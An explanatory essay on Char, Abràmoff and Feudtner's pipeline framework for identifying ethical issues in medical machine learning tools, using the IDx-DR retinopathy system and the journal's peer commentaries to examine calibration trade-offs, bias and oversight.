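# Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner's Pipeline Framework for the Ethics of Machine Learning in Health Care

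## What the framework is for and how it is laid out

The pipeline framework is a method for finding the ethical questions that a medical machine learning tool raises, from the first idea for the tool to its everyday use on patients. Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner proposed it in *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications* (2020). The American Journal of Bioethics published the paper as a target article, the main paper of an issue, printed with short invited responses called open peer commentaries. They call these tools machine learning healthcare applications (ML-HCAs), meaning any clinical tools built on algorithms that learn from data. Examples include software that reads a photograph of the eye and software that estimates a patient's chance of dying.

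Danton Char is a paediatric cardiac anaesthesiologist at Stanford University who also does empirical research in bioethics, according to his speaker profile for PMWC, a precision medicine conference. Chris Feudtner works at the University of Pennsylvania and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa, founded Digital Diagnostics, which sells autonomous diagnostic software, and was its chief executive when the article came out. He disclosed that post in the article, along with patents, patent applications, ownership and consultancy related to the subject. He is now the company's executive chairman, and its *Leadership* page lists John Bertrand as chief executive.

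A product of that same company, then called IDx, prompted the article. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to market IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina and a leading cause of blindness. FDA (2018) described the system as the first medical device to use AI to detect more than a mild level of the disease. No clinician has to interpret the image or the result, as Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018) explained, so a primary care doctor can use it without an eye specialist. This makes the system autonomous, whereas an assistive tool advises a clinician, who then decides.

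Char and colleagues say the authorisation made medical machine learning a clinical reality rather than an enticing possibility. In their later reply to the commentaries, *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner add that ethical concerns were a significant part of the FDA's scrutiny before it approved the system. They also cite stem-cell therapies as a promising technology that was set back because people failed to anticipate its ethical problems.

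### Why the authors wanted a map

By 2020, writers on medical AI had raised many ethical concerns, but Char and colleagues objected that these were coming to light in a "reactive, ad hoc, and fragmented" way. Their own citations support this. On privacy, they cite a news report that the Royal Free hospital in London breached UK data law in a deal with Google's DeepMind covering 1.6 million patients. On data ownership, they cite a New York Times story about the Sloan Kettering cancer centre's deal with a start-up, and on accountability, a report that IBM's Watson had fallen far short of what IBM promised in cancer care. In each case, journalists were writing about a deal or product that already existed. The paper's examples from outside medicine are similar. Aircraft accidents drew attention to automated flight controls, and reporters found racial bias in software that courts were already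 using in sentencing.

Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner think finding problems one at a time is especially harmful when the problem is "wicked", an idea that two planning theorists, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, set out in 1973. A tame problem may be very hard, but people agree on what it is, and a solution is either right or wrong. A wicked problem has no single correct formulation. It is part of systems that have related problems, and it involves social values, so its solutions are only better or worse. With a tool that predicts which patients will die soon, for example, an engineer may see a problem of accuracy where a family sees a danger that doctors will give up too early, and no measurement will settle which of them has described the problem correctly.

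Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner conclude that the first job is to state the problem well. They open with a line from a 1957 operations research textbook, that a problem well put is half solved, and they borrow from a group of planning techniques called problem structuring methods. In these methods the people involved, ideally a diverse group, draw a shared map of the problem and revise it as they learn. They argue that such a map may help people notice more of the decisions they are making and more of the consequences. That is plausible, but the article supports it only with general research on decision-making. Char and colleagues did not compare assessors who had the map with those who did not.

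Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner drew much of the framework's content from a literature search. With help from librarians at Stanford's medical and law schools, they searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for articles from January 1, 1995 to July 25, 2019 that combined terms for AI, health care and ethics. Of the 306 articles the search produced, they included the 61 that discussed clinical implementation of AI. They found 37 more references by following citations backward and forward. They also searched legal and government sources such as the Federal Register, but did not give a count. Finally, they added some considerations that they believed nobody had yet examined.

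The appendix gives the terms and totals for the literature search, but the authors do not explain how they derived a list of ethical considerations from the papers they found. Their bibliography has fewer than 60 entries, too few to include every paper they counted. The search closed more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it could not have covered concerns specific to general-purpose chatbots.

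### Five challenges that shaped the design

Before presenting the framework, Char and colleagues describe five difficulties that any method for identifying ethical concerns must handle. These difficulties serve as design requirements, and an assessor can also use them to judge rival frameworks.

Nobody knows in advance what a new technology will do once hospitals adopt it. Char and colleagues fault ethical frameworks that start from guiding principles without first looking systematically for potential problems. A committee can agree that a tool should do no harm without knowing where harm might come from. Char and colleagues therefore propose a wide and thorough search for problems. This makes foreseeable consequences less likely to be missed, which they describe as a way to manage the uncertainty rather than reduce it.

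**AI exceptionalism** is the view that AI raises ethical problems so unlike those of other medical technologies that it needs its own ethics. Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner see "no sound reason as yet" to believe this of medical tools. They argue that machine learning tools carry out standard medical tasks, such as diagnosis and prognosis, using standard clinical information, such as laboratory values and scans. Doctors and ethicists already know a good deal about the ethics of those tasks and data, and most of that knowledge should apply to machine learning too. A framework therefore need not concentrate on exceptions, though it should leave room for them.

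The argument is reasonable as a starting presumption, but it depends on the word "standard". Familiar inputs and tasks do not guarantee that what happens between them is familiar, and Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner acknowledge elsewhere in the article that these tools may raise "perhaps unique" concerns. Several commentators later disputed the point. The conclusion also suits a company that had just taken a product through the FDA, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it.

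The framework is meant to cover applications ranging from fully autonomous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy in primary care to non-autonomous mortality predictions that guide insurance and the allocation of resources. A framework that fits both has to be fairly generic, so it cannot supply the detailed knowledge needed to assess any particular tool. That knowledge has to come from people in several disciplines, and Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner hope that a common framework will make it easier for these people to work together.

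According to Char and colleagues, many computer scientists in the field had given up on broader ethical analysis because they considered it unworkable or too slow to keep up with development. They turned instead to "algorithmic fairness", the attempt to show by computation that a tool is free of bias between groups. This approach is attractive because developers can perhaps correct a bias they can measure. But the correction assumes a full understanding of where and why the bias arises. If that understanding is wrong, the fix can introduce new, more complicated biases.

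There is a further objection, which seems to me the more serious one for an assessor, so it deserves a concrete case.

If a hospital used a mortality prediction tool to hold down its costs or its death statistics, a fairness test would not detect this, because the tool could still be equally accurate for every racial group.

Patients, clinicians, engineers, entrepreneurs, hospitals, insurers and regulators all have an interest in machine learning tools for health care. Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner want a framework to make room for each group's concerns, "commensurate with their expertise". They do not explain that qualification, which matters in practice because patients have little expertise in setting the threshold of a diagnostic test but have to live with its errors.

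### The four rows

Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner respond to these challenges with a four-row chart. The top row is the development pipeline, the sequence of activities that takes a tool from conception to implementation. The second row lists the evaluation and oversight tasks that run parallel to that work. The third contains key questions meant to bring out issues of value at each point, and the fourth lists the ethical considerations those questions lead to. Some of these considerations are long-standing in medicine, such as whether benefits and burdens fall fairly across populations.

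The chart leads from facts about a tool to the values at stake in it. At calibration, for example, designers choose the score above which the tool will report disease, a technical setting that also involves a judgment about which patients to protect from which harms. The matching oversight task is to check how often the tool is right in ordinary patients. A useful question is how many missed cases the designers accepted in exchange for fewer false alarms, and who made that choice. The ethical considerations are whether the benefits outweigh the harm from the errors, and whether that harm falls evenly on different patients.

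The names of the stages vary a little within the article. The abstract lists conception, development and implementation. The body has four headings: conception, development, calibration, and a final one that combines implementation with evaluation and oversight. That last heading could suggest that oversight begins only once a tool is in use, but the chart shows oversight alongside the whole pipeline.

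Validation, the testing of a tool's accuracy on patients, has no heading of its own. Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner discuss it mostly under calibration, where they call for validation studies in general patient populations as well as in rigorously managed trials. They also list validation methods under conception, among the things outsiders should be able to audit, and warn under implementation that accuracy measured on idealised data typically drops in real settings. An assessor whose hospital treats validation as a separate step will need to collect material from all three headings.

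### Using the chart in three directions

An individual or a group can start at any stage of the chart. The obvious use is to go to the stage a tool has reached and work through the questions there, which may prompt new ones.

Char and colleagues also want assessors to look back at the choices made earlier in a tool's development. People who adopt a tool at a late stage inherit the results of those choices, which the paper calls its "ethical operating characteristics". A hospital that buys a finished retinopathy system did not select the training data or set the threshold for disease, but both will affect its patients. This is probably the most valuable part of the method for a buyer, because purchasing decisions otherwise tend to start with the product as it stands.

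Looking forward means anticipating later development and use, including use in other settings. The same hospital might foresee that patients will take a negative result for diabetic retinopathy to mean that their eyes are healthy in general. Developers can also look forward, and they benefit more because they can still change the design.

Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner expect the chart to be most useful to groups whose members come from different fields. Discussing the whole pipeline should give such a group a shared picture of the tool and make the group less likely to focus on one concern and neglect the rest. Drugs and other devices also pass through conception, development, testing and use, so the group can compare the new tool with technologies it already knows. Char and his colleagues see this comparison as a practical check on exceptionalism.

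### Three caveats

Char and colleagues call the framework's map "undoubtedly incomplete", especially in the links between stages and ethical considerations, and leave it to others to fill in. They even count this as a strength, because a gap is easier to notice on a map than in a loose collection of concerns. That is true of a stage with nothing written under it, but less convincing when a stage already lists many considerations and is missing one, since no space looks empty.

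The framework also does not settle who should be responsible for what. It is meant to help anyone who wants or has to think about a tool's ethics do so systematically, so an assessor can finish with a thorough list of concerns without anyone assigned to them. *Planning for the Known Unknown*, an essay in the same issue of the journal, raises the legal question of who can be held responsible for a final clinical decision if nobody can easily examine how the algorithm reached its output.

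Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner mainly aim to identify ethical concerns, a step they describe as necessary but not sufficient. Somebody must still weigh the concerns against each other and decide, which takes detailed knowledge of the particular tool and its setting. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 2022 review, accordingly lists the framework as descriptive. Char and colleagues later write that the framework can guide groups in "identifying and evaluating" ethical issues, but the narrower claim is safer to rely on. The chart can show a committee that a lower threshold would catch more disease but also raise more false alarms, but it contains no rule for weighing one against the other.

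## What to ask at each stage

### Conception

An assessor should first ask the developer what the tool is for, which patients it should serve and what would count as success. Char and colleagues want developers to state this openly so that clinicians, patients and regulators can judge whether they support the goal and whether the tool is likely to achieve it.

The declared use of IDx-DR is specific enough for a clinic to compare each part of it with its own patients. The system checks for retinopathy that is more than mild in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. If the vendor, the purchasing department and the clinicians each describe a different purpose for a tool, there is already a problem.

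Char and colleagues also ask for auditability, meaning that people who rely on a tool can check whether it does what its makers say. An audit should cover the algorithm's design, the training data, the training process and the validation methods. It should also cover the first clinical study, whose designers need to fix the outcomes and analysis in advance.

It is hard to tell how much explanation this requires. Char and colleagues write that stakeholders need not understand a tool's inner workings in detail, but in the next paragraph they demand an "explainable architecture" that matches the way physicians reason. Their comparison with MRI scanners suggests a way to reconcile the two statements. A doctor who orders a scan may not know how the scanner works, but an engineer could take it apart and explain it. On this reading, someone must be able to inspect the tool, but not every stakeholder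 has to.

That solves only part of the problem, because a tool can be open to inspection without reasoning like a physician. A company could build one large neural network, open its training data to auditors and demonstrate its accuracy in a preregistered trial. Clinicians could then check whether the network does what the company says, but it would still fail the architectural test.

The architectural test does fit IDx-DR. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe separate detectors for the signs that doctors look for, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm that combines their outputs. But most of these detectors are neural networks, so an engineer may see which sign the system reported and still not know why.

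Char and colleagues give good reasons to want such a structure, arguing that opaque systems are more prone to catastrophic failures and to hidden biases from their training data. But it is more useful for an assessor to ask separately whether the maker has shown that the tool works on patients like theirs, and whether anyone can find out why it got a case wrong. A hospital should not buy a tool without evidence that it works on such patients. Being able to explain errors matters most for autonomous tools, since no clinician checks the output before it affects the patient.

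In the United States, explainability also affects whether the FDA has reviewed the tool. Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition of the exclusion is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). A hospital may therefore buy a well-explained tool that the FDA never examined.

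**Locked or continuously learning.** A locked tool stays fixed in use, while a continuously learning one updates itself from new data. A continuously learning tool is harder to evaluate because the version in use may differ from the one tested. It may also start to make errors if its new patients differ from those in the training data, for example because more of them have the disease. Locked tools can also go out of date. Char and colleagues use the term "association half-life" for the way the patterns behind a prediction weaken as populations, technology and care change. In chronic diseases, harms take years to appear, so collecting the outcome data to check for this may add costs to a tool that was meant to save money.

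In the US, manufacturers must generally make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing a tool after approval, but a 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, and it recommends telling users about the plan in the labelling. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. The current version, issued in August 2025, is also non-binding (FDA, 2025).

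Few manufacturers use these plans. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The consultancy Innolitics, in its *2025 Year in Review*, counted 30 among the 295 authorised in 2025. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that most tools on the market are locked, and that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event in the FDA's adverse event database.

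The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. The agency has made finalising it a priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA also requested comments on monitoring generative AI devices after sale, among other topics (FDA, 2026). An assessor should therefore ask for the change plan, a list of updates so far and the tool's measured accuracy after each. If the manufacturer has no plan, the hospital needs to know who would notice a slow decline in accuracy.

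Whether a tool is **assistive or autonomous** affects who is responsible for its mistakes. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, but this is exceptional, so a buyer should check for such a clause. A tool labelled assistive is autonomous in practice if the clinic gives its doctors no time to review the output.

**Conflicts of interest.** Char and colleagues count payments and share ownership as conflicts of interest, but also an organisation's operational interests where these differ from what is best for each patient. IDx funded the 2018 trial, and the company's founder was its first author. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final, while graders at an independent centre judged the eye images without seeing the system's answers. These safeguards make it hard for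 a sponsor to influence the result, although the sponsor still has a large say in what the trial measures.

### Development

The main questions about training data are whose data they are, who is missing from them and what the developer trained the tool to predict. Char and colleagues cite heart-risk scores from the Framingham study, which overestimated risk in some non-white populations and underestimated it in others. Training a tool to predict the wrong thing can cause similar errors. Almarie and colleagues describe a widely used program that treated health spending as a measure of medical need. Because unequal access to care affects spending, the program systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were.

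This kind of bias appears as different error rates between groups, which can be seen only if someone breaks the results down by group. Public documents seldom contain enough information to do this. Almarie and colleagues found that only 26 of the 168 device summaries from 2024 reported race or ethnicity, and only 49 gave both sensitivity and specificity. A buyer will usually have to ask the manufacturer for the figures.

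Training data also record what doctors did, which can make a treatable condition look hopeless. Suppose 100 patients arrive with an injury that 40 of them would survive with full treatment. Their doctors believe the injury is nearly always fatal and withdraw care from 90, who die. Of the 10 who receive full treatment, 4 survive. The records now show 96 deaths in 100 cases, and a tool trained on those records will predict death. If doctors follow the tool and withdraw care from the next 100 such patients, all of them die and the prediction looks even more accurate.

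An ordinary accuracy test will not expose this problem, which van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) name in their title, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including stem-cell transplant recipients. Their survival then worsens because they no longer get the treatment, and nobody notices if better equipment would now save them.

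A tool that learns from the outcomes of its own decisions could make matters worse. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving those outcomes less statistical weight, though this leaves the tool with less data to learn from. An assessor can ask whether the records show when and why treatment stopped, and how patients with a poor prognosis fared when they received full treatment. Those patients are an imperfect comparison, because doctors probably kept treating the ones who looked most likely to recover.

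Developers also have to choose between routine clinical records and research-grade data. A tool trained on routine records can repeat mediocre practice, while one trained only on research data may miss knowledge that matters in ordinary clinics. It helps to ask who labelled the training cases and by what standard. If a tool agrees closely with local doctors but poorly with an independent expert standard, it may have learned the doctors' habits.

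The remaining questions concern the people who supplied the data. Who owns the records? Can anyone trace an item in the dataset back to a patient? Did any of the data come from personal devices, social media or financial records? Char and colleagues leave open whether patients' privacy rights should expand or shrink.

Char and colleagues give more attention to price. Insurance premiums and patients' co-payments have funded much of the data that large health systems hold, and clinicians added value by interpreting the scans and biopsies. The developer adds further value but does not create all of it. Char and colleagues compare this with disputes over the price of drugs whose development began with public or charitable funding. A hospital could end up paying full price for a tool built on its own patients' records, so it should settle the terms before it hands over the data.

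### Calibration

A diagnostic tool's accuracy has several measures. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease whom the tool correctly identifies, and **specificity** is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly clears. A patient who has just received a result needs to know how likely that result is to be right. The **positive predictive value** is the share of positive results that are right, and the **negative predictive value** is the same measure for negative results. Both predictive values depend on how common the disease is.

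Raising the cut-off, the score above which a tool reports disease, lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Choosing the cut-off is a value judgment because no measurement can determine how many false alarms are worth one missed case. That depends on how bad each error is and for whom. Char and colleagues point out that even a tool that beats current practice on every measure will make particular kinds of error, in proportions that somebody has chosen.

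The trial by Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's results with expert grading of more detailed images. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It returned a usable result for 96.1% of the patients whose images the experts could grade, a measure called determinability.

This hypothetical example uses 10,000 such patients. In one clinic, 20% have the disease, close to the 19.4% among trial participants who joined before or outside a special effort to recruit high-risk patients. In another, the rate is 5%, an illustrative figure. Accuracy is assumed to be the same in both clinics, and unusable results are assumed to be equally common in people with and without the disease. The stricter cut-off, also invented, lowers sensitivity to 80% and raises specificity to 96%.

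| Patients out of 10,000 | 20% diseased, trial cut-off | 20% diseased, stricter cut-off | 5% diseased, trial cut-off | 5% diseased, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease found | 1,676 | 1,538 | 419 | 384 |
| Disease missed | 246 | 384 | 62 | 96 |
| False alarms | 715 | 308 | 849 | 365 |
| Correctly cleared | 6,973 | 7,380 | 8,280 | 8,764 |
| No usable result | 390 | 390 | 390 | 390 |
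| Positive predictive value | 70% | 83% | 33% | 51% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

(Patient counts are rounded.)

With the same software and the trial cut-off, a positive result is right seven times in ten in the first clinic but only one time in three in the second. In the first clinic, about 78 of the 390 patients without a result have the disease, so if nobody refers them to a specialist, the number of undetected cases rises from 246 to 324.

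In the first clinic, the stricter cut-off produces 407 fewer false alarms but misses 138 more cases, so it avoids about three false alarms for each extra missed case. In the second clinic, it avoids about fourteen. A clinic might accept the extra missed cases if its patients wait months for an eye specialist, since unnecessary referrals delay people who need treatment, but it might not if its patients rarely return for another test.

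The severity of the missed cases also matters. The system missed 25 people with disease in the trial, but judging by the photographs, only one of them had a form that threatened their sight.

The trial figures need careful reading. The measured sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. Another 40 participants had no expert grading, and sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the system had been wrong about all of them.

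The standard of truth is also uncertain. Char and colleagues point out that many diagnoses cannot be labelled simply right or wrong. In this trial, a scan that measures the thickness of the retina found swelling at its centre in 19 people, but the experts reading photographs had recognised it in only 6 of them.

Finally, an assessor should ask whether the system is equally accurate, and equally able to produce a result, across groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity or specificity. However, 47% of the 73 participants they could not analyse were Black, compared with 28% of those they could. They report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else gives a probability of less than 1 in 100 that a gap this wide would arise by chance. Forty of the 73 had no expert grading, so these figures cannot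 show whether the system itself fails to read Black patients' eyes more often. A buyer should request the breakdown by race for the other 33, whose images the system rejected.

### Implementation, evaluation and oversight

The eye system shows how far measured accuracy can fall outside the laboratory. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's photographs, which were taken by clinic staff with four hours' training, and partly to its more ordinary mix of patients. The trial also used a stricter reference standard, so part of the drop reflects a harder test rather than worse performance.

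Older computer aids for reading mammograms and electrocardiograms looked valuable in preliminary studies. According to Char and colleagues, later evaluations of how front-line clinicians used them failed to demonstrate a benefit and raised the possibility of some harm. A hospital should therefore ask for accuracy figures and, more importantly, for evidence that patients do better when clinicians have the tool.

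It should also decide who will recheck the tool, how often and against what earlier standard. Afdideh and colleagues tested a statistical alarm that compares new patients' data with a reference group. With batches of 500 or more, the alarm detected every switch to a different hospital's patients and raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital. It was less reliable with smaller batches, which is a problem for small clinics. It also cannot detect a change in how patients' data relate to their outcomes, so staff still have to follow up what happened to patients.

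When a tool makes a mistake, people tend to judge it more harshly than they would a human. Char and colleagues consider this a bias if the errors are equally likely and equally harmful. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, so a clinic that rejects the eye system for missing 13% of cases may end up missing more. However, those studies did not test the doctors on the trial's patients. Some extra caution about machines is still reasonable, because one flaw in the software can cause the same error in every clinic that uses it. Char and colleagues accept that established practice may deserve some privilege while a new tool's effects remain uncertain.

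A new tool takes up some of clinicians' limited attention. Staff may ignore its output as noise or follow it blindly, and its advice can gain an authority its designers never intended. Outside medicine, people who challenge an algorithm's recommendation have often had to produce stronger evidence than the evidence behind the recommendation. An assessor can look at how often clinicians override the tool and what they must do to record a disagreement. If they almost never override it, they may have stopped checking its output. An assessor can also look at the work needed to operate the tool. In the eye trial, nearly a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils before the system could give a result.

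Unplanned uses, such as cutting costs with a mortality prediction, also need monitoring. People might also mistake a retinopathy test for a general eye examination. In the 2018 trial, the system did not flag 6 of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration. It was not meant to detect either condition, but a patient told only that the test was clear may not know that.

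Finally, the hospital should ask who will not get the tool. Based on experience with electronic records, Char and colleagues fear that large, well-funded health systems will have better access and that patients of smaller practices will fare worse. Cheaper equipment can help, but it changes the product. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a later version of the eye system with a less expensive handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. Digital Diagnostics funded a new study at eight primary care sites to test it. A small clinic that buys this version should look at that study's results, because the 2018 figures came from a different camera.

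## What the commentaries objected to and how the authors replied

The American Journal of Bioethics printed at least eleven open peer commentaries on the article, most of them two or three pages long. Even some of the critical ones welcome a systematic approach before criticizing this one. Some objections concern gaps, which Char and colleagues had already acknowledged by calling their framework incomplete. Others concern where the framework starts or how they developed it, and that acknowledgment does not answer them.

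Char and colleagues published a reply whose subtitle calls the framework "Valuable, Even Necessary, but Never Comprehensive". This goes further than their first caveat, because "never" implies that the framework will stay incomplete however much others add to it. The main title describes a framework "to Evaluate" ethical considerations, although the article had aimed chiefly to identify them. Char and colleagues begin the reply by arguing that ethical problems should be anticipated, citing failures of machine learning outside health care and growing concern about its use in medicine. That is a good reason to have some framework, but it does not show that this one starts in the right place. To judge that, a reader has to test the objections against the article itself.

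### Whether machine learning is exceptional

Char and colleagues argued against AI exceptionalism partly by claiming that medical tools use essentially standard clinical information. Skorburg (2020), in *What Counts as “Clinical Data” in Machine Learning Healthcare Applications?*, argues that this is untrue of a large and growing part of the field. Blood tests and scans come from a patient's dealings with health professionals, but many newer tools, especially in mental health, use data that people produce while doing something else. Researchers hope to recognise anxiety from how people tap and scroll on their phones, and depression from the movements a fitness tracker records. Skorburg cites a review of 75 studies that looked for signs of mental illness in social media posts.

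Many of these data fall outside the rules that protect medical records. Research ethics has tended to treat public data as harmless, so studies that use them often aren't reviewed. Skorburg's counterexample is a public dataset of New York taxi rides, from which researchers inferred drivers' incomes, home addresses and religiosity. Someone could learn about a pregnancy or an addiction in the same way. Skorburg also cites a 2017 news report that Facebook had told advertisers it could identify teenagers who felt insecure or worthless.

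Skorburg acknowledges that Char and colleagues mention data from personal devices, social media and financial records, but objects that the questions in their chart are either too broad to help, such as what the overall goal is, or too narrow, such as whether the training data could perpetuate bias. The first caveat covers this, because an assessor can add better questions, such as where each input came from, whether the people who produced it knew that it might end up in a medical tool, and which privacy rules apply to it.

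Even with the caveat, the premise about standard information is false for these tools. But it is less clear that machine learning makes them exceptional. Much of the danger in the taxi case came from linking records, which people can do without machine learning. So Skorburg has shown that some tools use exceptional data. This is narrower than Skorburg's own conclusion but easier to apply, because an assessor can check it for each tool. It hardly affects a system like IDx-DR, which reads photographs that clinic staff take for that purpose.

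Lewis (2020), in *Where Bioethics Meets Machine Ethics*, agrees that many of the ethical issues are familiar but sees one clear exception in developers' need to state moral rules much more formally than other people do. For example, a committee can decide that a tool should treat all groups equally without specifying what should be equal, but a programmer needs that detail.

The earlier example of the eye system in two clinics shows how hard that can be. Suppose the two clinics were two groups of patients at one hospital, and that 20% of the first group and 5% of the second have the disease. At the trial cut-off, the system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, so by that standard it treats them equally. But a positive result is correct 70% of the time in the first group and only 33% of the time in the second. The hospital could bring those two figures closer by using a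 stricter cut-off for the second group, but it would then miss a larger share of the cases in that group.

Char and colleagues ask for equivalent accuracy across groups and list sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values among the measures of accuracy, but they do not say which of these should be equal. When a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect test generally cannot have equal values for all of them across the groups. This gap is worse than the first caveat suggests, because a committee could record that the tool is equally accurate for everyone without noticing that it had chosen one meaning of "equally" over another.

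Anyone who sets the cut-off for an ordinary blood test faces the same conflict, and Char and colleagues themselves say that every diagnostic test involves such trade-offs, with or without machine learning. Lewis claims only that machine learning differs in degree, which seems right. Unlike a doctor, autonomous software can't depart from its rule when a patient's case is unusual.

Bærøe, Jansen and Kerasidou (2020) directly oppose Char and colleagues in the subtitle of *Machine Learning in Healthcare*, "Exceptional Technologies Require Exceptional Ethics". That conclusion needs a separate argument, because an exceptional technology can still raise questions of consent, safety and fairness that doctors and ethicists already know how to discuss. The argument would have to show that the familiar concepts are inadequate, as Skorburg tries to do for consent and for the distinction between public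 and private data.

### Whether the map is new or flexible enough

Char and colleagues wrote that the field lacked any conceptual map. Swirsky, Gu and Boyd (2020) dispute this in *An Ethical Framework to Nowhere*, pointing out that researchers have spent more than twenty years developing value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology.

A team that designed a mortality prediction tool this way would work out whom the tool affects and which of their values are at stake. It would ask those people what they want from the tool and what they fear about it, and study how particular features help or hurt them. The team might discover that families treat a single percentage as final. It could display a range instead and check with the families whether that was better.

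The charge that the framework is unoriginal is only partly fair. Char and colleagues cite a related paper on finding the values inherent in a design and another on anticipating the ethical effects of new technologies. Their claim was specific to medical machine learning, and value-sensitive design does not come with a list of medical questions. Skorburg, who is otherwise critical, credits them with bringing together separate lines of ethical inquiry. In value-sensitive design, the team also goes out and asks people what they think. Char and colleagues recommend diverse groups of stakeholders but offer no method for learning the views of patients outside the group.

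Swirsky and colleagues also object that the framework ties ethical concerns to a linear sequence of development stages, and they expect technology to change too fast for this approach. They recommend "agile" ethics, in which a team addresses concerns in short, repeated cycles and adapts as the technology develops. In another commentary, Nabi (2020) predicts that within a decade people will be writing editorials about how wrong most current assessments of AI were, but expects human values to outlast the technology. If so, the chart's technical questions will become outdated sooner than the ethical considerations listed beneath them.

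The framework is less rigid than Swirsky and colleagues suggest. Assessors can start at any stage and look backward or forward, and Char and colleagues expect a shared map to change as its users learn. But the article has no rule for when to reopen an earlier decision and return a tool to its designers because of a problem that appears in use. This omission matters most for continuously learning tools, which are in effect still in development while doctors use them. None of the three caveats deals with it. A hospital could set its own rule and reopen the assessment whenever the manufacturer changes the software or the hospital extends the tool to new patients.

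Rapid cycles are riskier in medicine than in most software because the errors in each early version harm patients. A team can test a new screen layout on families every week, but it should not experiment as freely with the cut-off for a diagnosis.

Irene Chen and co-authors proposed another pipeline in 2020, in *Ethical Machine Learning in Healthcare*. It has five steps: choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, developing the algorithm, and following up after deployment. These steps also run in a line, so the pipeline does not satisfy Swirsky and colleagues' demand for flexibility. Its advantage is that Chen and co-authors, who build it on social justice, start earlier, with the choice of which health problems to work on, whereas Char and colleagues start with a proposed tool and ask what it is for. A hospital that assesses only the tools on offer will never see that patients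 with a neglected disease lose out when nobody builds a tool for it.

Chen and co-authors also make defining the outcome a separate step. The choice of outcome led to one of the best-known failures of machine learning in medicine.

### Structural injustice

The failure was in the program mentioned earlier, a commercial product that treated health spending as a measure of medical need and affected millions of patients. Its developers had excluded race from the inputs to avoid bias. But *AI Ethics Is Not a Panacea* (McLennan, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains that spending was not a race-neutral measure. Black patients incurred about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

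Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same illnesses, but the white patient's care costs $9,000 a year and the Black patient's costs $7,200. If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the white patient gets it, even if the program predicts both costs perfectly. Someone who compared how accurately the program predicted costs across racial groups would find nothing wrong.

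McLennan and colleagues doubt that training the program to predict a different outcome would necessarily have made it fair. A program trained to predict death, for example, would learn partly from differences between hospitals, because critically ill patients die more often in hospitals that serve disproportionately many minority patients, even after adjustment for severity of illness. The program might then treat the results of worse care as facts about the patients.

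McLennan and colleagues call the pipeline framework a solid step forward but insist that frameworks are never enough. They consider it unclear whether the many published AI ethics guidelines have changed how anyone builds these systems. They want development teams to be more diverse and to design tools with the communities that technology has harmed.

In another commentary, researchers who study health disparities and data science made a similar objection. They would make disparities the starting point of the process and involve equity researchers before development begins, because later corrections come too late for patients the tool has already harmed. Their example is a race adjustment in one estimate of kidney function, which could make a Black patient's result look up to 20% better. This may delay referral to a kidney specialist, and a machine learning tool that uses the estimate could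 repeat the error in large numbers of patients. They also warn that doctors' notes may contain biased language. Medical records seldom show whether patients felt their doctors were biased, so even a careful comparison of accuracy between groups can miss part of the problem.

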